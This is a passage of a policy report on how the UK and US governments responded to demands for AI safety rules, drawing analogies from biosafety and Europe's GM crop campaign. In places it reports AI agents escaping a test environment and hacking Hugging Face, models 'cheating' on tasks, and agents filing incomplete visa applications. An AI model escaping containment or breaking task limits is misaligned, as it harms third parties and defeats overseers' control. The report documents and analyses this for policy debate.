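The critics of this research have now won a ban on federal funding, which the Cambridge statement did not ask for, but their technical arguments probably don't deserve most of the credit. Between the 2014 statement and the 2025 order, Covid-19 and the suspicion that scientific leaders had covered up a laboratory accident turned biosafety into a partisan cause. The government still controls only those who want its money. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the country would require a new statute. A bill to create an independent review board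 reached the full Senate in September 2025 (the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025)), but it too concerns federal funding. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described rules for private research as something officials would explore.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Harrison studied the European campaign against genetically modified crops to find out whether protest could bring about a pause in AI. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the study and surveyed six historians, so it is much more thorough than his table's estimates for other technologies.

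In the 1980s Green politicians and environmental groups questioned the safety of genetically modified crops, but most Europeans had never heard of such crops. In 1990 the European Community passed its first rules, which had member states vote on whether to approve each crop and let a government temporarily ban an approved one if it had new safety concerns. Both powers later proved useful to campaigners.

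Public opinion turned against genetically modified crops between 1996 and 1999. Opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Modified crops arrived in Europe at about the same time, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with the safety of the crops, but newspapers became much more hostile to genetic engineering.

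In 1997, several governments banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had already approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups leafleted shoppers and pressed supermarkets to remove modified ingredients. Iceland, a British chain, did so in March 1998, and the other major supermarkets followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five countries announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. They had enough votes to do this without a law imposing a moratorium.

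Expert pressure could not have achieved this, since most scientists who assessed the crops thought them safe. The supermarkets could remove modified ingredients without settling the scientific argument. The ingredients saved them little and offered shoppers no obvious benefit, so removing them was cheaper than losing customers. Ministers had a similar incentive, because voters were angry and Green parties were in several governing coalitions. Monsanto, the leading seed company, spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998 but could not make shoppers want its products. Harrison warns against giving the supermarkets too much credit, because the first national bans came before their decisions. The supermarkets' withdrawal made it easier for governments to go further.

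Activists also destroyed crops in test fields, which raised the cost of research. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the shrinking market would have discouraged companies anyway.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. By then the ruling could change little, because Europe had adopted its labelling rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004. Most of the later approvals were for imports, largely for animal feed.

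In 2018 European farmers still planted only roughly 100,000 hectares of modified crops, against more than 70 million in the United States. A 2015 law let governments ban cultivation without claiming a safety risk, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. The limits the campaign won on farming therefore outlasted both the moratorium and the defeat at the WTO. Those limits are now weakening for newer techniques. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

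The campaign reached policy and output on Schumaker's scale, but probably had little impact on safety, because there was little danger to reduce. Harrison accepts that the crops are safe and that Europe over-regulated them. Anyone who thinks AI safety advocates have too much influence could cite this case as a warning, since the pressure that stopped the crops would have worked whether or not the fears were justified.

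In 2023, Harrison considered whether protest could persuade the United States to pause AI development on its own within about five years. He thought it possible but difficult. Polls showed majority support for some kind of pause, and small protests had attracted wide press coverage, as they had in the campaign against modified crops. But no governing party wanted a pause. He expected boycotts to fail because AI has so many uses and many models were free. He also doubted that European governments could repeat what they did in 1999, because the EU's AI law would largely prevent them from setting stricter national rules for the most capable models.

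The supermarkets' role may be the hardest part of the campaign to reproduce. They could replace modified soya with ordinary soya without most customers noticing. A bank or hospital that drops one company's AI model will probably buy a rival's, which might reward the safer developer but would not slow the industry. The NIH's method would also have limited reach because private investors pay for most frontier AI training. A government can refuse to buy models from a company that doesn't follow its safety rules, but that threat is weak if the company has plenty of other customers.

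## What did the United Kingdom do with the demand for AI safety rules?

The British government gave AI safety advocates a testing institute but not the law they wanted. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests many of the most capable models before release. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of those models, but by the end of November 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The institute can therefore test only what companies choose to give it, and the White House was able to interrupt its access in September 2026.

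### A testing institute without legal powers

In April 2023, a month after the open letter that called for a pause, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had just warned in the press about the race towards superhuman AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited researchers from universities and companies, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers set up the institute inside a government department, so they did not need an act of Parliament.

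By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

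Companies give the institute their models voluntarily. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Access then improved. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

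The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. Some of its published findings concern whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, keep to the limits set for them. In 2026 it described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises its research on "cheating", in which a model breaks the rules of its task or pursues something outside it. The research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

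On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The next day Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. A government body was now giving warnings similar to those campaigners had given since 2023.

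The institute is a substantive response by the government, because officials now do publicly funded work that they did not do before. But no company has to submit a model or act on a result. It is hard to tell whether the institute's findings have led any company to delay a release.

Voluntary access also proved fragile. Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The company said only a set of American organisations could use the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.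 The White House relented in October, and the institute resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports.

A British statute might not have prevented this. If it covered only models on sale in Britain, it would have missed Mythos 5.1, and an American company that received opposite instructions from London and Washington would probably follow Washington's.

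### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

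The institute's remit no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with them. His claim that the new name reflected what the team had "always focussed on" understates the change, because the government's 2023 plans for the institute had included tests for biased outputs and discrimination.

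The remit still covered the possibility that AI models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on this risk, which he said the country must not ignore.

Critics thought the renaming diluted the institute's purpose. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the defence partnership signalled a turn towards using frontier AI in the military and security services. It warned that the vulnerabilities of such systems could threaten national security. The partnership Kyle described was for assessing what models can do, not deploying them. But in October 2026 Narayan announced the urgent use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, so the critics were right that the government would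 be keen to use the technology as well as test it.

A more sympathetic reading is that the new name helped the institute survive. Kyle announced it in the same week that Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, when the new US administration was openly impatient with talk of AI safety. An institute that worked on weapons and hackers was easier to defend to Washington than one that also assessed bias. Kyle did not give this as his reason, and the institute might have survived under its old name. But its later budget and its letter to Burnham suggest that ministers were not winding down work on severe risks. Advocates worried about discrimination lost the institute's help, but those worried about biological attacks or uncontrollable AI kept nearly everything they had asked for.

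### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The first King's Speech after the election, which set out the government's planned laws, committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. According to the same article, an opinion piece that argues for a law, a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 did not appear, and neither did a consultation expected in autumn 2025.

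The government originally planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit models like the one behind ChatGPT to the institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report from June 2025. The government postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle then planned a "comprehensive" bill, also covering copyright, for the next session of Parliament.

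These reported reasons matter because a government can also delay a law when it does not know what to write. Here the government had already chosen a duty that officials could define, and the institute could carry out the tests. Adding copyright to a bill about dangerous models probably made legislating harder, because Elton John, Paul McCartney and other artists were already fighting the government over a proposal to let AI companies train on protected work unless its owners opted out.

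When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A medical regulator, for example, would deal with an AI tool in a hospital. This approach works less well for harm that occurs before anyone puts a model to use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. No hospital or bank was using those agents, so there was no point of use for an existing regulator to oversee.

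After that incident, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it seemed a better way to get models tested. He wanted to ensure public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. But the government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

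### The campaign in Parliament

As the government's bill grew less likely, campaigners proposed more drastic measures. In May 2026 ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI, backed a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it and 11 MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment would have given ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, but could have challenged an order in the High Court.

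On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent the human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system. That power would probably matter more than the ban, since a company may not know a model fits the definition until it has built it.

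More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter asking Burnham to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government help.

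AI safety advocates had influenced Parliament more than the government. Ministers also rejected the kill switch, which the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had proposed again in the House of Lords. Someone who thinks these advocates have too much influence could still reasonably object to a campaign group drafting a bill and publishing the letter that promotes it.

Another peer, Lionel Tarassenko, tabled amendments to the cyber bill on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. They were closer to the government's abandoned plan than a ban was, and the government would find it harder to explain refusing them.

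The cyber bill is the government's closest step to binding rules. It requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extends security duties to data centres. In October Narayan promised amendments on AI risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and said: "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI and society, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* she also warns that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident. A hospital would then have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent might not have to.

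### Why the institute came first

The two demands had reached very different levels on Schumaker's scale by 30 November 2026:

| Level | Public expertise | Binding law on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reached | Reached |
| Agenda | Reached in 2023 | Reached by 2024, with the manifesto and King's Speech |
| Policy | Reached by ministerial decision | Not reached |
| Output | Reached: the institute has money and tests models | Nothing to enforce |
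| Impact | Unclear | None from a law, though the prospect of one may have encouraged companies to cooperate |

Ministers could create the institute by spending money and hiring people, whereas a law also needed time in Parliament. Labour had the votes to pass one after winning a majority of more than 150 seats in 2024, but the government also had to be willing to impose requirements on companies, most of which were American.

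Those companies had little reason to resist the institute, which tested their models at public expense and left every release decision to them. Most were already allowing the tests, so the narrow bill would have added little to their costs. It would mainly have stopped them from withdrawing. That would have been valuable to advocates, but ministers expected the law to reduce investment and American goodwill, and saw little to gain from it while the companies were cooperating.

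This largely fits the argument by Dryzek and his colleagues that governments meet demands that serve their existing purposes. Testing AI for cyberattack and weapons risks served national security, while regulation seemed to threaten growth. Their argument doesn't fully explain why security concerns didn't lead to a law on AI developers in 2026, after AI agents had broken into real organisations. The government instead strengthened a cyber law that mostly binds the organisations under attack, which Britain can regulate more easily than companies in California.

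The institute may also have made it easier to postpone the law. Narayan named it first when an MP asked him how the government was ensuring responsible AI development, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the institute was not simply a substitute for legislation, because it existed before Labour made its promise and the narrow bill would have depended on its scientists.

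Ministers had a reasonable case for relying on cooperation as long as it gave them access to nearly every important model. A badly drafted law could have damaged that cooperation. The interruption in September weakened this case but did not lead to a new bill. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls for international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly and have independent experts check how they manage risks. British law did not yet impose either duty on developers. President Trump, whose country is home to most of those developers, had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

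## What has the US federal government done with AI safety demands?

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier AI companies to test their models for severe risks or report dangerous failures. Presidents had responded with company pledges, executive orders and a small testing centre, all of which they or their successors could change without Congress. President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models, and President Trump cancelled the order less than fifteen months later. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, six companies signed a White House accord that let them write their own standards. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and could veto the bills.

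### Pledges and an order

In July 2023, two months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish the models' abilities and limits. They also promised to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) said the government was getting companies to act at once while it moved "urgently on regulatory action".

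Apple signed the voluntary White House commitments in 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using a detailed rubric for each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

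The researchers could score only what companies had made public. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero, so the results may understate how many promises the companies kept. The scores also don't show what the pledges changed, because some companies were testing their models before they signed.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to tell the government how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. This was a substantive response to the demand for transparency, although the public would not see the reports. The order set no minimum safety standard and gave no official the power to stop a release.

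Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to require regular reports, but had not finished it. Trump would have needed votes in Congress to repeal a statute. The politics had also changed. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the federal government later came to worry more about overregulation.

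### The testing centre

The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The institute could not require companies to hand over their models, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test theirs before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that month. "Safety" disappeared from the name, as it had in Britain, but the testing continued. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

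The centre probably outlasted Biden's order because it required nothing of companies and its work on cyber and biological threats was useful to any president. It still has no basis in statute. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that a draft bill would have written CAISI into law, making it harder for a later secretary to close or redirect.

The centre has since become weaker. It dismissed a new director within days of hiring them in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.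 Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Whether the centre resumes publishing, including results that embarrass a company, would be good evidence of who is right.

### Voluntary review and informal approval

In the months before April 2026, Trump officials dismissed the national security risks of AI and were mainly concerned with overriding state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in Washington to Anthropic's announcement that month of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence.

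On 2 June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release. Officials had to finish the details by 1 August, and the White House said they did, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But the White House would share the framework only with selected companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The government was now arranging the outside testing that advocates had asked for, but nobody outside the scheme could tell what a company had to submit or what counted as a bad result.

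The government may have had more control in practice than the order gave it. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The journalist Shakeel Hashim writes in the AI policy newsletter Transformer that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

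If these reports are right, the White House had acquired something close to the power to block a model, one of the advocates' strongest demands. It had done so without a statute, a published test or a way for companies to appeal. An official could use such a power to delay a dangerous model, but also to favour one customer over another or, as in September, to keep new models from a British testing institute. Companies had reasons to cooperate, since the government is both a customer and a possible regulator, but they could go to court if a request became too burdensome. Advocates can fairly count any delay for testing as a change in conduct, but relying on another would be risky because the next request depends on what the president wants.

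### What the accord gave the letter-writers

On 16 September 2026 twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed it, but so did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, so the coalition extended well beyond the AI safety community. It cited the summer's incidents and asked for three things as a minimum:

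- The government, and not the companies, should "set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine models before companies deploy them, including for internal use.
- Federal law should leave states free to add stricter rules.

The coalition did not ask for a slowdown, but employees of AI companies addressed one in a separate letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly called for pacing the development of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. For a few weeks, the heads of several companies and many of their critics agreed that development might be going too fast.

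On 29 September Trump met industry leaders at the White House, and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls on models, a team to run those controls, an outside audit and a review by the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

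The wording of the accord gives a fair idea of how far it met each demand:

| Demand | What the accord provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets binding standards | Companies "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" | Not met |
| Mandatory, independent evaluation | Companies agree to work with "independent auditors" | Partly met: outside checks, but no duty to have them |
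| States stay free to set stricter rules | A pledge without legal force, so state laws stand | Nothing lost, but no protection against a later federal law |
| A slower pace (employees' letter) | Monitoring, audits and board reviews | Not met |

The coalition wanted the government to "set" standards, but under the accord the companies "establish" them. This is the central difference, because a company that helps write a standard can make sure it already complies. The auditors' task is also narrower than it sounds. According to Hindustan Times, they are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This would catch an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company, but it might miss a model that helps a customer write malicious software if the designers had built it to write any software a customer asked for.

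Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argued the day after the signing that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Others share his view that the law already covers much of this. On this view, the accord could gain legal force if Congress wrote its four layers into a statute, or if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, acted against a company that broke its public promise.

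The FTC would find some of the promises much easier to enforce than others. It could prove that a company had advertised an outside audit and never commissioned one, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "establish best practices". It would also have to show that the false claim was likely to matter to customers, and its leaders would have to want the case. Trump, who appointed them, describes the accord as companies regulating themselves. Writing the accord into law would solve the enforcement problem, but it might only oblige companies to keep doing what they already do.

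### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Clayton leads it with the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine companies or give them orders.

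The Force met for the first time in mid-October and adopted a charter. It asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, so its report is due in February 2027, when a new Congress will be starting on its own bills.

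Clayton has been tougher on companies than the accord. He wants them to report incidents quickly, and says the public expects the government to be "the cop on the beat". During tests, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering making incident reports mandatory. That would meet one of the advocates' more modest demands, but it would probably need Congress to act and is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to regulate. Clayton has rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would keep going.

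*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such an organisation for American stockbrokers. The law requires most brokerage firms to join that organisation, which can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI organisation without legal backing would be weaker, because a company it expelled could stay in the market.

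On 3 December the Force met the accord's signatories and announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety and announces a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

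The accord has deadlines, which the pledges of 2023 mostly lacked. On 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. It will take longer to learn whether the auditor can test unreleased models, publish a critical report and keep its role if the company is displeased. The accord still has no penalty and no enforcer with legal powers, and the companies choose their own auditors. But they are supposed to have those auditors three months after signing, and no federal statute is likely to work as fast.

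### Three bills and a company's draft

Congress was considering proposals for much stronger measures by early December. Three of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up regular evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim.

The oldest of these bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Trahan revised it in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December. At about the same time, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and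 Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same short name.

Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a private draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. It builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which would apply only to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. Those developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. The four texts compare as follows:

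| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside evaluators registered with the government |
| Power over release | Emergency orders | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a release | A federal judge can halt a model if the Commerce Department asks |
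| Stricter state laws | Stay | Stay | Stay | Some give way |
| Pace of development | Disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new models | No direct limit, though licensing could delay a release | Regulator may limit how fast capabilities grow | No general limit |

MONITOR comes closest to the demand for licensing. SAFE would let a company go ahead unless officials objected, but officials would have staff inside the company and would set binding safety standards for its models. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. FRONTIER is the weakest of the three on the coalition's main demand, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

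Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much damage. The power might still have been useful last summer, because the standard covers harm a model could do, and officials might have argued that agents breaking into other companies' systems could do far more harm than they had. The high threshold would protect companies against hasty or politically motivated orders, but the public would have to rely on officials proving the danger in time.

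Of these four, only SAFE deals directly with the pace of development. The regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what they put into developing new models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. But the bill only permits these measures, and leaves any decision to slow development until later. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill, which Hashim overlooks in describing SAFE as the first to tackle pacing. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in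 Biden's order, and that breaking the law could mean up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

SAFE would also start slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Trump signed it in June 2027, evaluators would not have their full powers until December 2028. Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because a centre with no permanent head would have to recruit enough specialists to work inside every major developer. Hashim considers 18 months a very long wait given the speed of AI research.

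Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow or stop a system after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill might not cover that break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others.

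### The votes

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any pending bill that the current Congress doesn't pass first. Lieu wants his bill passed before then.

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. If all the Democrats voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republicans, which is plausible because senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. SAFE currently has one Republican sponsor.

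In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin argues that a veto-proof majority for strong rules would be hard to achieve at today's level of concern. He works for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has no reason to understate the chances of strong rules. He sees better prospects for measures that already appeal to both parties, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and perhaps kill switches, or for adding AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. These are mostly the demands that leave companies the most control, so a campaigner who wants licensing could see several laws pass and still consider the new Congress a failure.

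Voter demand for AI safety is easy to overstate. Crowell & Moring report an exit poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined two issues. Voters also approved local restrictions on data centres. Crowell & Moring count more than 40, while Landes cites a count of about 33 and says the campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Someone who voted against a data centre because of the cost of power may have no opinion on model evaluation. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, but still ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing to the Democrats.

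### Incidents, the election and the advocates

The new testing agreements and Trump's June order came after the Mythos announcement but before the Hugging Face break-in and well before the September letters, so neither the break-in nor the letters can have caused them. The administration seems to have changed its mind about testing because of a model's abilities, after years of warnings had failed to persuade it. Advocates had spread the idea of pre-release testing, and an office that could do it already existed.

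The break-in clearly affected the timing of legislation. Presenting the SAFE outline, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer also cited the incidents. But most of the ideas were older. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed mandatory government testing before release in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its core came from a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published seven weeks earlier (*Congress moves at tech pace*). As with the laboratory accidents of 2014, a scare gave legislators a reason to act on proposals that others had prepared.

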